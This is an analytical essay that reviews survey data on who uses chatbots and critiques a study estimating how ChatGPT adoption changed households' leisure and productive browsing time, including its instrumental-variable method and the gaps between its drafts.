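The gap in use between men and women has mostly closed. Gottfried and colleagues found that 50 percent of men and 47 percent of women used chatbots in February 2026, whereas men had been 11 percentage points ahead in 2024. OpenAI reported a similar finding from its own data in September 2025. Men were still more likely to use chatbots every day, by 27 to 20 percent. The shares of men and women who have "ever used" chatbots can therefore converge while a difference in habits persists.

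The evidence on education is thinner, and it suggests that the gap is narrowing but still open. NORC compared two polls from 2025, four months apart, and found that people with less education had the biggest gains in both personal and workplace use. Use was still higher among more educated people in June 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, which draws on a Census Bureau survey of AI use in households. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, cites a 2026 study by Wang, Zhou and Liu in which AI use rose with education and income and fell with age. The center also notes as a weakness that the study's measure of use ran from "less often" to "almost constantly", with no option for people who never use AI.

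The best recent figures on income are from Pew, which found that 41 percent of lower-income adults, 49 percent of middle-income adults and 66 percent of upper-income adults used chatbots in February 2026. As in the browsing records, the gap between the middle and upper groups was larger than the gap between the lower and middle groups.

| | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
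| ChatGPT on home computers, Q4 2024 (Blank and colleagues) | 7.0 | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| Any chatbot, February 2026 (Gottfried and colleagues) | 25 | 1.61 | 2.79 |

These two rows don't establish that the income gap more than tripled. Pew asked individuals about every chatbot on every device, which raises the rates and allows a larger gap between groups. Its income groups are also further apart. For a household of three, Pew's upper group starts at about $155,600 and its lower group ends at about $51,900, adjusted for local prices, whereas the high-income group in the browsing study seems to start at $100,000.

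The comparison shows that the income gap did not close once chatbots became common. With about half of adults using them, upper-income people were still 1.6 times as likely to do so as lower-income people. The gap has most likely held since 2024, but a firmer answer would require asking the same income groups the same question in both years.

### Age since 2024

Age is the only dimension with a long data series on ChatGPT itself. The appendix to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives, for every year since 2023, the share of adults in each age group who said they had used ChatGPT. The last three columns are calculations that compare the youngest group with the oldest.

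| | 18–29 (%) | 30–49 (%) | 50–64 (%) | 65+ (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33 | 21 | 13 | 4 | 29 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| 2024 | 43 | 27 | 17 | 6 | 37 | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| 2025 | 58 | 41 | 25 | 10 | 48 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| 2026 | 61 | 55 | 37 | 19 | 42 | 3.2 | 6.7 |

Up to 2025 the series looks much like the invented example. The gap in percentage points grew fast and the ratio fell, while the odds ratio hardly moved. Older people followed roughly the same path as younger ones, but a long way behind. The series also supports Blank and colleagues' finding that the age gap widened during 2024, at least in percentage points.

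The pattern changed between 2025 and 2026, when use among people over 65 almost doubled while use among those under 30 rose by only 3 points, which is within the margin of error. All three measures of the gap fell. The drop from 48 to 42 points between the youngest and oldest groups could still be chance, because the 2026 figures alone have margins of error of 4.3 points for the youngest group and 3.0 for the oldest. The near-doubling among over-65s is too large to be chance.

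Pew changed its question in 2026, the same year the gap narrowed. Before then, it asked only people who had heard at least a little about ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, and that year it also asked about other chatbots. The change may explain some of the narrowing, but probably not much, since people who have never heard of ChatGPT will rarely have used it.

People aged 30 to 49 were 17 percentage points behind the under-30s in ChatGPT use in 2025 but only 6 points behind in 2026, while their lead over the over-65s grew from 31 points to 36. The main divide had been between people in their twenties and everyone else. By 2026 it was around the age of 50, when 57 percent of adults under 50 had used ChatGPT, compared with 28 percent of older adults. Blank and colleagues' data had already shown middle-aged households increasing their lead over old ones in 2024.

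Pew found a much wider age gap than the browsing records show. In early 2024 Pew found that 43 percent of people under 30 had used ChatGPT, while the rate among young households in the Comscore panel was between 14 and 18 percent. The two sources' figures for older people are much closer. The gaps differ partly because Pew counts people while Comscore counts computers, and because the age groups are different. The comparison still suggests that home-computer records miss far more young users than old ones, perhaps because young people use ChatGPT on phones, at work or at school. If so, Blank and colleagues understated the age gap.

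People may not admit in surveys to using AI. Blank and colleagues cite research by Ling and Imas, who link this underreporting to a wish to make a good impression. Underreporting would distort the age gap only if some age groups were more reluctant than others to admit using AI.

The age gap has narrowed since the study's data ended, certainly between people in their twenties and those in their thirties and forties, and probably between young and old. It is still the largest of the gaps. In 2026, people over 65 used ChatGPT about as much as people aged 30 to 49 had in 2023.

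Over-65s may not catch up soon. Roughly three-quarters of them told Pew that they never use chatbots. Among non-users of all ages, about seven in ten said they were unlikely to start in the next 12 months, and only 21 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to. If all of that 21 percent started, the share of American adults using chatbots would rise from 49 percent to about 60 percent.

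## Whether ChatGPT changed how households spent time online

Blank told Stanford that people use ChatGPT to be more productive, "giving them more time to spend on things they enjoy". If this causal claim is right, households that adopted ChatGPT spent more time on online leisure in 2024 than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what those households would have done without ChatGPT, so the researchers had to estimate it.

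### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

In an appendix, Blank and colleagues measure how much more browsing grew between 2022 and 2024 in households that adopted ChatGPT than in households that never used it. They compare households with similar incomes and ages in the same metropolitan area. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates, which are in natural logarithms.

| Time spent on | Estimate | Extra growth among adopters (%) |
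|---|---|---|
| All sites | 0.508 | 66 |
| Leisure sites | 0.392 | 48 |
| Productive sites | 0.539 | 71 |
| Mixed-use sites | 0.407 | 50 |

By this measure, adopters did more of everything, but their productive time grew more than their leisure time, and leisure's share of their browsing fell slightly. The estimates are precise, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 35 to 62 percent for the increase in leisure time. If they measured the effect of ChatGPT, they would mean that chatbots lead people to spend more time on chores, nearly the opposite of the study's conclusion.

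Blank, Schubert and Zhang don't treat a link between adopting ChatGPT and browsing differently as proof of ChatGPT's effect, because the same event can cause both. Suppose someone loses their job in 2023, starts using ChatGPT to draft cover letters, and spends much more time at the home computer searching for vacancies and taking online courses. The records would show a household that adopted ChatGPT and did far more productive browsing, but the layoff caused both changes. In their November draft, the researchers add that the estimated effect could be large in such a case even if ChatGPT had no effect on browsing.

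People's jobs could also bias the results. Some people first come across ChatGPT at work, and those in jobs where it is useful may have different skills from other people. Their browsing might have changed differently from their neighbors' even without ChatGPT.

The November draft has some evidence that these worries are justified. Adopters increased the share of their time online that they spent on sites ChatGPT could largely replace. That makes sense if they had more to look up, but it would be odd if ChatGPT were replacing those sites. Adopters' browsing had also started to diverge from other households' before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't have started the divergence.

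### Using 2021 browsing to predict adoption

Assigning ChatGPT by lottery would solve the problem, because layoffs would then be about equally common among winners and losers, and any later difference in browsing would come from ChatGPT or from luck. Since there was no lottery, Blank, Schubert and Zhang used an instrumental variable (IV), an outside factor that made some households more likely to adopt ChatGPT and, they argue, affected changes in their browsing only through that adoption.

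Blank, Schubert and Zhang use exposure as their instrument, defined as the share of a household's 2021 browsing that ChatGPT could largely replace. Because exposure is based on 2021 browsing, later events such as a layoff in 2023 can't change it. The researchers compare browsing in 2024 with that in 2022 because few households used ChatGPT before 2024 and longer periods smooth out short-term fluctuations.

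Blank, Schubert and Zhang use the logarithm of exposure, so a one-unit increase multiplies exposure by about 2.7, for example from 5 percent to 13.6 percent. On average, a household with 13.6 percent exposure was 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024 than one with 5 percent, and its leisure browsing had grown by 2.9 log points more.

With 1,000 households at each level of exposure, the more exposed group would have 19 more adopters. Its log leisure time would also grow by an average of 0.029 more per household, for a total of 29 across the group. If exposure affects leisure only by leading people to adopt ChatGPT, the 19 extra adopters must account for that entire total. Each one's log leisure time would have to rise by about 1.5, which is equivalent to multiplying leisure time by about four and a half.

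The same division gives the other results. The third column below is calculated from rounded figures, so it differs slightly from the published estimate.

| Time spent on | Effect of exposure on time | Divided by 0.019 | Published IV estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 0.024 | 1.26 | 1.243 |
| Leisure sites | 0.029 | 1.53 | 1.512 |
| Productive sites | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.011 |
| Mixed-use sites | −0.006 | −0.32 | −0.285 |

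The link between exposure and browsing is modest and unsurprising. Blank and colleagues calculate that a household one standard deviation more exposed than another (a typical difference) increased its total browsing by about 3 percent more than the other did, and its leisure browsing by about 4 percent more. The huge effects appear only after dividing these numbers by 0.019, or multiplying them by about 53.

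Economists usually use an F-statistic to check how reliably an instrument predicts adoption, and they worry when it is below about 10. Here the F-statistic is 104, so exposure clearly predicts adoption, but shifts it only a little. A household one standard deviation more exposed was 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT.

The researchers also control for differences between households by comparing those in the same income bracket, age bracket and metropolitan area. With eight income brackets, six age brackets and about 210 areas, there could be some 10,000 such groups, averaging only about four households each. They also account for the broad kinds of site each household used in 2021, because a household that spent a lot of time on education sites would otherwise have high exposure just for that reason.

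The remaining difference is between households with similar tastes. Two households might each have spent a fifth of their time on education sites in 2021, one on Instructure, where teachers post coursework, and the other on Quizlet, where students make flashcards. The language model scored Instructure 3 out of 5 and Quizlet 5 out of 5. Both households were studying, but only the Quizlet household gets a high exposure score.

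The results apply to households that adopted ChatGPT because of their past online activity, not to those that would have tried it anyway, perhaps out of curiosity. Blank and colleagues point out that these households probably had more to gain than most, so the effect on an average adopter could be smaller.

### How large the effects are, and how uncertain

The table shows the IV estimates as multiples, where 1 means no change. The last two columns are rough calculations from the published estimates and t-statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error).

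| Time spent on | IV estimate | Multiple | Rough 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 1.243 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.5 |
| Leisure sites | 1.512 | 4.5 | 1.1 to 18.5 |
| Productive sites | 0.011 | 1.0 | 0.36 to 2.8 |
| Mixed-use sites | −0.285 | 0.75 | 0.22 to 2.6 |

The leisure result is barely statistically significant. The data are consistent with an 11 percent increase, which would be an unremarkable finding about a popular new website, and with an eighteenfold increase, which would be hard to believe.

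The researchers did not detect a change in productive time, which is much weaker than showing that it stayed the same. The paper's abstract describes this time as unchanged, and the best estimate is a rise of about 1 percent, but the interval runs from a fall of nearly two thirds to almost a tripling. A household with six hours of chores a week might have cut them to just over two or increased them to 17. The efficiency figure of 76 to 176 percent depends on productive time having stayed about the same.

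The shares of browsing time are more informative.

| Share of browsing time on | Change (points) | Rough 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure sites | +30.7 | +16 to +45 |
| Productive sites | −21.5 | −37 to −6 |
| Mixed-use sites | −9.2 | −20 to +2 |

Leisure's share rose by 16 points even at the low end of the IV interval. This is the study's most precise finding about behavior, and the simple comparison gave the opposite sign. The two methods don't clearly disagree about hours. The simple comparison's growth estimates were 1.66 times for total time, 1.48 for leisure and 1.71 for productive time, all within the IV intervals. The IV method therefore changes the estimate of how households divided their time, but mostly adds uncertainty to the estimates of hours.

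The estimates for total time are also hard to reconcile with the job-loss explanation. People who lose their jobs spend more time at the home computer, so the simple comparison should exaggerate ChatGPT's effect on total browsing. Removing that bias should have lowered the estimate, but it rose from 1.66 times to 3.5 times. The interval is wide, so the increase could be chance, or the method may be capturing unusually responsive households. Exposure may also affect browsing in some way unrelated to ChatGPT.

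### Do the numbers add up?

Households spent very little time on ChatGPT itself. Each log unit of exposure raised the average share of browsing time spent on ChatGPT by 0.053 percentage points. Dividing this by the extra adoption gives about 2.8 percent of browsing time per extra adopter, or 17 minutes in every ten hours. According to the IV estimate, these adopters more than tripled their total time online.

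Five minutes with a chatbot might replace an hour of searching, but it would free only time that people were already spending on chores. In the study's data, productive sites took about 55 percent of browsing time in 2021. If a household spent 100 hours online and ChatGPT did all its productive tasks instantly, it would have 55 hours to spare. Growth of 3.5 times means about 247 extra hours, which must come from time spent away from the computer.

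The estimates for the separate categories don't add up to the total either. The table applies each multiple to 100 hours of browsing, split by the 2021 shares. Leisure, excluding adult sites, was about 12 percent of browsing. The table counts everything not labeled productive or mixed-use as leisure, which raises leisure's share to almost 19 percent and makes the final total as large as possible.

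| | Hours before | Multiple | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive | 54.8 | 1.01 | 55.4 |
| Mixed-use | 26.6 | 0.75 | 20.0 |
| Leisure and everything else | 18.6 | 4.54 | 84.4 |
| Sum of the categories | 100.0 | | 159.8 |
| Published estimate for all sites | 100.0 | 3.47 | 347 |

The categories add up to 1.6 times the original time, less than half the published figure of 3.5 times. With the narrower figure for leisure, they add up to 1.4 times. For total browsing to reach 3.5 times its original level while productive time stayed flat and leisure grew to 4.5 times, leisure would have had to be at least 70 percent of browsing from the start.

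Estimates in logarithms need not add up, so this mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. Each estimate averages proportional changes, so a household that spends two hours a month online counts as much as one that spends 200, apart from the survey weights. The next example uses two invented households.

| | Productive hours | Leisure hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First household, before | 1 | 9 | 10 |
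| First household, after | 1 | 36 | 37 |
| Second household, before | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Second household, after | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Leisure time quadruples in one household and stays the same in the other, so its average growth in logarithms is a doubling. Productive time is flat. Since leisure was half of all time at the start, combining the average growth of the two categories gives a total 1.5 times its starting level. The average of the two households' total growth, again in logarithms, is 1.9 times, and the actual hours went from 20 to 47, or 2.35 times. The estimate from the categories is lower than both because the household whose leisure grew had far more leisure to begin with.

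Something similar could explain part of the gap in the study if the households that responded to ChatGPT were already heavy users of leisure sites. That seems unlikely, since the method relies on households that spent more time in 2021 on sites such as Wikipedia and Quizlet. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the interval for total time starts at 1.3 and includes both 1.4 and 1.6.

The shares fit the category estimates much better. In the 100-hour example, leisure rises 34 points, from 19 percent of the total to 53 percent. With the narrower definition, it rises 28 points. The published estimate of 30.7 is between the two. The simple comparison is also consistent, because its categories add up to about 1.6 times and its total is 1.66. The IV estimate for total time doesn't fit, and it is best not to rely on it.

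The multiple can also be large because a household started with very little leisure. Going from two minutes a month to nine is the same 4.5-fold increase as going from 20 hours to 90. Many households probably started with little, because leisure is such a small category in this study.

### What else could link exposure to leisure

The IV method requires that exposure be related to later changes in browsing only through ChatGPT. Even a small violation would change the estimate considerably. Suppose households with 2.7 times the exposure would have increased their leisure by 1 percent more than others anyway. Subtracting that from the 2.9 percent leaves 1.9, and dividing by the extra adoption gives an estimate of 1.0 instead of 1.5. ChatGPT would then have multiplied leisure by 2.7, not 4.5. A 3 percent difference would eliminate the estimated effect.

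Blank, Schubert and Zhang argue that the details of what a household browsed in 2021 are unlikely to cause sudden events in its life years later. This is a good answer to the job-loss problem, but it is less convincing for slow, predictable changes. A student who used flashcard sites in 2021 may well have graduated by 2024, and a 13-year-old has turned 16. Both changes could affect how the family uses its computer.

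In early 2021, many American children were still doing some of their schooling at home because of the pandemic. Several of the biggest high-exposure sites serve students, including Edgenuity, which provides online courses for schools, and MathXL, which provides math homework. Schoolwork could therefore have given families with children high exposure in 2021. As schools returned to normal and the children grew older, these families may have started using the home computer for games instead.

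The controls partly address this by comparing households that spent similar amounts of time on education sites. They can't fully separate families with schoolchildren from adults taking courses, because the two groups use different sites within that category. The November estimates also compared only households that were of similar size and gave the same answer about whether children lived there, but the March estimates leave out both controls. Restoring the control for children would be a useful check, and the data for it exist.

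Some evidence goes against this explanation. If schoolwork had been moving off home computers between 2022 and 2024, productive time should have fallen in exposed households relative to others. The estimated link between exposure and productive time is zero to three decimal places, although a decline of up to about 2 percent per log unit would still fit the data. Most schools had also reopened before the 2022 starting point.

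In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written answers above its search results to users across the United States. People who look up a lot of facts would have noticed this most, and they tend to have high exposure. They could finish their research faster without visiting ChatGPT, but the IV method would still attribute their extra leisure to the small number of additional ChatGPT adopters.

Blank and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. If true, it would barely weaken the broader claim that generative AI gave people more leisure. But the estimated effect per ChatGPT user would be too large, because the gains would have gone to many more people than the method assumes.

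Users the records miss, such as people who use ChatGPT only on their phones, make the effect look smaller in a simple comparison but can make it look larger when an instrument is used. Suppose exposure leads 38 more households in every 1,000 to use a chatbot, but the records show only 19 of them. The 29 units of extra leisure should then be divided by 38 rather than 19, which gives 0.76, or 2.1 times as much leisure instead of 4.5 times.

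Exposure may also affect how much people use ChatGPT, not just whether they try it. The most exposed households spent a larger share of their time on it. Some households would have tried ChatGPT anyway but used it more because of their exposure. If their leisure grew as a result, the method attributes that growth to the extra adopters, and the estimate is too high again.

To support their method, the researchers track the link between exposure and browsing quarter by quarter, because they can't calculate an effect of adoption before ChatGPT existed. In the year before the release, more exposed households showed no significant difference in total, leisure, productive or mixed-use browsing. The increases in leisure and total time came mainly in 2024, when adoption also picked up.

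This check is stronger evidence against a large pre-existing difference than against a small one. The estimate that exposure raised leisure by 2.9 percent has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. If the quarterly estimates are about as noisy, the check would probably have missed a difference in growth of 1 percent a year before the release, which over two years would account for most of the effect. The check also covers only one year, because the year before that is used to define exposure.

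The late timing counts against explanations whose effects would have shown up straight away in 2023. It doesn't rule out Google's AI answers, which also arrived in 2024, or gradual changes such as children growing up.

### What changed between the two drafts

The November draft used a different version of the same method. It used monthly records instead of a single comparison between 2022 and 2024, measured exposure over a later base period, and didn't take the logarithm of exposure. It also lacked the March version's controls for the kinds of site each household used. The table converts both sets of time estimates into multiples.

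| | November draft, 2023 | November draft, 2024 | March paper, 2024 against 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on all sites | 0.03 | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| Time on leisure sites | 0.27 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Change in leisure's share (points) | +24 | +30 | +31 |

The text of the November draft describes "little change in overall browsing time", but the estimates in its table show large falls. They imply that adopting ChatGPT cut a household's total browsing by 97 percent in 2023, which would reduce ten hours online to 16 minutes. The estimated fall is 93 percent for the whole period after ChatGPT's release and about two thirds for 2024. All of these estimates except the one for 2024 are statistically significant.

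A chatbot could not make people abandon their computers to this extent. Because the results were statistically significant, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the November method probably had a deeper problem. Adoption was also very low in 2023, so the method divided by an even smaller number. In March, Blank and colleagues changed the design, and the estimated effect on total time went from a large fall to a large rise.

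The November claim that people moved away from productive sites has a similar weakness. The draft's tables of IV estimates include none for productive time as a whole. The closest is a fall of 5.732 in the share of browsing on sites where ChatGPT could do four or five of the main activities. If 1 stands for all browsing, as in the draft's estimates for leisure, that is a drop of 573 percentage points, which is impossible because a share can't fall by more than 100.

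The likely reason is that unusual behavior tends to fade. A household that spent half its time on Wikipedia and homework sites in the base year will probably spend less than half on them later, whether or not anyone starts using ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues defined exposure as the share of time on these sites, so the most exposed households were likely to show the biggest drop anyway. The March design reduces the problem by measuring exposure in 2021 and starting the comparison in 2022. It also focuses on leisure and productive time, which overlap less directly with the definition of exposure.

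The results for particular kinds of site also varied, and the estimate for search engines went from a large gain in share to a large loss.

Leisure's share is the exception, rising by 30 points in the 2024 estimates of both drafts. The close match is probably partly luck, because the researchers changed what counted as leisure. The November draft labeled most mixed-use sites as either productive or leisure, and leisure made up around 35 percent of non-users' browsing in the periods it examined. The March draft's leisure category is much narrower. Still, the direction of the estimate stayed the same when the labels, base period and controls changed, unlike that of the estimates of total time.

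### Evidence from other methods

Other research suggests smaller effects. According to a summary by the advertising research organization ARF, a working paper based on detailed browsing data found that search activity eventually fell by more than 20 percent after people adopted language models. Visits to education sites and smaller sites also fell. A drop of that size in one activity is much easier to reconcile with a tool that takes up 17 minutes in ten hours than a tripling of all time online would be.

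A randomized experiment does not need an instrument. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 active ChatGPT users and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Because assignment was random, a recent layoff, for example, would be about equally common in both groups.

People who gave up AI for two weeks met more people in person and spent more time socializing. They were also slightly less lonely, and the difference lasted at least two weeks after they resumed using AI. Productivity was the most frequent use of AI named by 84 percent of participants. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to a chatbot.

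Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI had more time for friends, at least over two weeks. You might expect the opposite if AI simply gave people more free time. The result doesn't contradict the browsing study, which covers only time on a computer, but it suggests one place the extra hours online could have come from. If using a chatbot means asking other people for help less often, some of the added screen time may replace time with other people, and a household with more online leisure wouldn't necessarily have more leisure overall.

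## What households used ChatGPT for

Blank and colleagues argue that online leisure rose because ChatGPT sped up productive tasks. This explanation works only if people used ChatGPT mainly for such tasks, since a rise in online leisure would be weak evidence of efficiency if they used it mostly for fun. The researchers couldn't read users' chats, so they looked at what else people did online around the time they opened ChatGPT.

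Blank, Schubert and Zhang argue that the websites a person visits around the time of a chat can be more informative than the chat itself. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a simple explanation of the Black-Scholes formula, which is used to price financial options, could be a student studying for an exam, an analyst preparing a presentation or a small investor considering a trade. A visit to a course website in the same half hour would suggest that the person is a student.

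### The half-hour comparison

The researchers measured how much time people spent on productive, leisure, mixed-use and advertising sites in about 3.6 million half-hour intervals of browsing from 2022 to 2024. People visited ChatGPT in about 0.2 percent of the intervals in 2023 and 1.1 percent in 2024. If the intervals are spread evenly over the three years, that is roughly 2,400 intervals in 2023 and 13,000 in 2024, so the results mostly describe 2024.

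Blank, Schubert and Zhang compared these half-hours with browsing by households that never used ChatGPT. The matched households were in the same age and income groups and online on the same day of the week at the same time of day. Without matching on day and time, the comparison might be between homework on a Tuesday afternoon and streaming on a Saturday night. The figures for never-users below are calculated from the published differences.

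| Share of browsing time on | Half-hours with ChatGPT (%) | Matched never-users (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive sites | 80.1 | 54.9 | +25.2 |
| Leisure sites | 7.6 | 21.3 | −13.7 |

Mixed-use sites accounted for another 9.5 percent of the time in half-hours when people used ChatGPT. The 80 percent is the share of time spent on sites labeled productive, regardless of what people did there, although UCLA Anderson Review describes it as time spent "seeking information, not fun".

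Blank and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT users might simply be more studious than other people, or might open ChatGPT on busy days. Future users already spent slightly more of their time on productive sites before ChatGPT came out. On days when they used it, their browsing over the whole day was also more productive than that of people who never did. Both differences were smaller than the difference in the half-hours when they used ChatGPT.

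The researchers do not state whether the half-hour figures include time on ChatGPT itself, which they count as productive elsewhere. If they do, that time accounts for part of the 25-point difference. ChatGPT took up around 0.3 percent of browsing time in 2024 and appeared in 1.1 percent of half-hours, which suggests that people spent about a quarter of those half-hours on it. By a rough calculation, that alone would raise the productive share by about 11 points, leaving more than half of the difference unexplained.

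### Schoolwork and chores

Blank and colleagues also list the 30 sites whose share of browsing time was furthest above the never-users' share, and the 30 whose share was furthest below it. The table shows some sites from each list.

| More common around ChatGPT | Points | Less common around ChatGPT | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | +16 | YouTube | −5 |
| Instructure (school and college courses) | +4.7 | Facebook | −1.7 |
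| Canva (graphic design) | +2.2 | Amazon | −1.1 |
| Quillbot (rewording text) | +1.3 | eBay | −0.7 |
| Discord (group chat) | +1.3 | Walmart | −0.28 |
| Indeed (job search) | +0.45 | Intuit (tax and accounting) | −0.27 |
| LinkedIn (professional network) | +0.38 | Wikipedia | −0.23 |

Google's 16 points equal almost two thirds of the 25-point difference in productive time, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers labeled that one site.

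Apart from Google, the clearest pattern on the "more common" list is schoolwork. Education sites make up 15 of the other 29 sites and 9.1 of their 17 points. They include Instructure, Quizlet, Blackboard, Chegg and several textbook publishers. Indeed and LinkedIn together add only 0.8 points. Students probably also account for some of the time on Quillbot and on Google, whose address covers Google Docs.

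There is much less sign of household chores. SIEPR gives job hunting, travel planning and shopping for laundry detergent as examples of productive tasks, but only job hunting is visible in the list. None of the 30 sites that stood out is a travel site, and shopping sites were less common than usual around ChatGPT use. So was Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax.

Low visit figures are hard to interpret, however. Blank and colleagues take the low figure for Wikipedia as a sign that ChatGPT replaced it, but the low figures for YouTube and Facebook as a sign that people didn't use ChatGPT for leisure. They have some grounds for this, because ChatGPT could help with all five of Wikipedia's main activities but only one of YouTube's. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT might have replaced some visits to Intuit. Replacement is a weaker explanation for the low figures for shops, because people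 who ask a chatbot which product to buy still have to buy it somewhere.

Because a large share of the use was for schoolwork, the time saved may overstate the gain in efficiency. Completing a correct tax return in half the time is a clear gain, but students write essays mostly to learn. If a student has ChatGPT write an essay in five minutes instead of spending three hours on it, the browsing records show a large saving of time, even though the student may have learned almost nothing.

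### What the half-hours miss

Blank and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in using the sites visited around a chat to infer its purpose. People may finish a task entirely inside ChatGPT, leaving no related site visits. They may also be doing several things at once, so the surrounding sites may be unrelated to the chat. The researchers expect these problems to affect the size of their results but not the overall pattern.

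The missing tasks are unlikely to be typical, though. In the paper's example, someone with a leaking tap used to spend 20 to 30 minutes on plumbing forums and videos, and now gets instructions from ChatGPT in under two minutes. That task would leave hardly any trace. The half-hour method is therefore more likely to find tasks for which people use ChatGPT alongside other sites than those where it may save the most time. It would also miss people who chat with ChatGPT for company or ask it for a bedtime story.

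Gholami and colleagues have some evidence on how common this is. Besides their Comscore data, they have browsing and chat records, starting in May 2025, from 308 people who installed tracking software in Chrome. Most chatbot use happened in sessions that also included a search engine, and sessions with a chatbot but no search were rare. This suggests that chats usually leave some context. But the typical session with a search engine lasted almost two hours, and sessions with both search and a chatbot covered about 21 different sites on average, so a session could easily include unrelated activities.

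### What people ask ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied the purpose of ChatGPT messages directly in *How People Use ChatGPT*, using a language model to sort them by topic and by whether they concerned work. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 percent of conversations. According to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to over 70 percent in a year. Only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent concerned games and role-play.

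These figures support Blank and colleagues' claim that few people used ChatGPT mainly as a game or a companion. They don't establish that the other uses were productive, because questions about a film's ending and about flu symptoms both count as seeking information. In a February 2024 Pew survey that Blank and colleagues cite, 23 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT and 17 percent had used it for entertainment. About three quarters of users had tried it for fun, although the survey doesn't show how often.

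"Non-work" also includes schoolwork. Padilla and colleagues note that about 10 percent of the messages studied by Chatterji and colleagues were requests for tutoring or teaching. A newer study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and counts coursework separately. In India, 61.5 percent of conversations were personal and 18.5 percent were for work, which leaves 20 percent for coursework. The Indian sample was young and included many students, so the share for coursework is probably lower in the United States.

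The results also depend on whose chats the researchers have. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share. Self-expression made up 40.7 percent of the non-work conversations, compared with 11.0 percent in OpenAI's worldwide data. People who share their chats with researchers may be unusual, and OpenAI's much larger sample is a better guide to ordinary use. However, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), its data exclude the versions of ChatGPT sold to schools and companies, and so understate educational use.

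ChatGPT's uses have also changed since the browsing data ended. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that images and other media made up 7.8 percent of messages after the company released a new image tool in April 2026. People still mostly asked for information or clarification outside work, but at work they were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task.

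### Which kinds of site lost and gained time

Blank and colleagues also estimated how adopting ChatGPT changed the share of browsing time households spent on different kinds of site, with the same IV method they used for leisure. The intervals below are calculated from the published estimates and t-statistics.

| Kind of site | Change in share (points) | Rough 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search | −17.7 | −33 to −2 |
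| News | −3.9 | −6 to −1 |
| Job search | −2.2 | −6 to +1 |
| Social media | +1.4 | −6 to +8 |
| Education | +5.3 | −3 to +13 |
| Entertainment | +8.0 | −3 to +19 |
| Games | +9.9 | +3 to +17 |
| Promotional | +24.2 | −8 to +57 |

Only the changes for search, news and games are clearly different from zero. The researchers say this pattern supports their explanation, because ChatGPT can replace a search or a news article but is not much use for playing games. However, they treat news as productive in the text of the paper and list it with the leisure categories in the results table. If reading the news is leisure, its decline doesn't fit the explanation.

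The estimate for search is also too large to take literally. It is a drop of 17.7 percentage points, but Google and Bing together made up only 15.6 percent of the average household's browsing in 2021. The households that responded to ChatGPT may have searched more than most, or the true effect may be nearer the small end of the interval.

The changes for the 14 categories in the full table add up to +27 points, but changes in the shares of a whole must add up to zero. Unless the categories overlap, sites outside the table must have lost about 27 points, more than search did. These may include the sites in Comscore's multi-use category, which appears elsewhere in the paper but not in this table.

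People spent more time on Google around ChatGPT use, even though search's share of total time online fell. Both can be true because a household might search a lot while using ChatGPT and less during the rest of the week. Search can also lose share without losing any time. If a household spends two hours on search both before and after its total time online rises from ten hours to sixteen, search's share falls from 20 to 12.5 percent.

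### Whether the saved time went into learning

The estimates are too imprecise to support Blank's "glass-half-empty" reading that people don't seem to use their free time to develop new skills. The best estimate for education sites is a gain of 5.3 points, and the interval includes both a small loss and a gain larger than the estimate for games. If total time online also rose, even an unchanged share would mean more hours of study. The result for job search is similarly unclear.

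Time on education sites is also a poor measure of learning once people can learn from a chatbot. If someone used to watch algebra lessons on a course site and now asks ChatGPT to explain each step, they would appear to be studying less. Others learn from YouTube, which counts as mixed-use.

Padilla and colleagues estimated that people who had started using chatbots made 152 fewer page requests a week to education sites in 2023, compared with an average of 170 before adoption. For online learning platforms alone, the estimated drop was 124, more than twice the earlier average of 56, so the direction of these results is more believable than their size. People may have studied less, studied with a chatbot, or finished assignments faster.

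### Lost visits to search and reference sites

If ChatGPT replaces other ways of finding things out, its users should make fewer searches. Padilla and colleagues followed 2,041 people who started using chatbots, comparing those who had started with those who had not yet done so. Searches jumped in the first three weeks and then returned to normal. From about the twentieth week, they were 21.7 percent below their earlier average. Searches containing a question word, such as "how" or "why", fell by a third, while searches for just the name of a website didn't clearly change. People apparently kept using Google to find sites but asked a chatbot some of their questions instead.

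Gholami and colleagues found that searches rose briefly after adoption, with no clear lasting fall, and that adopters visited a wider range of sites than before. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) presents one of the two studies as evidence that chatbots replace other sites and the other as evidence that they complement them. The difference may be mostly due to timing. Gholami and colleagues followed people for only 12 weeks after adoption, too short to detect a decline that starts in week 20. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found both patterns in the same households, with more searching at first and less later on. The decline came sooner among later adopters, perhaps because ChatGPT could search the web itself by then.

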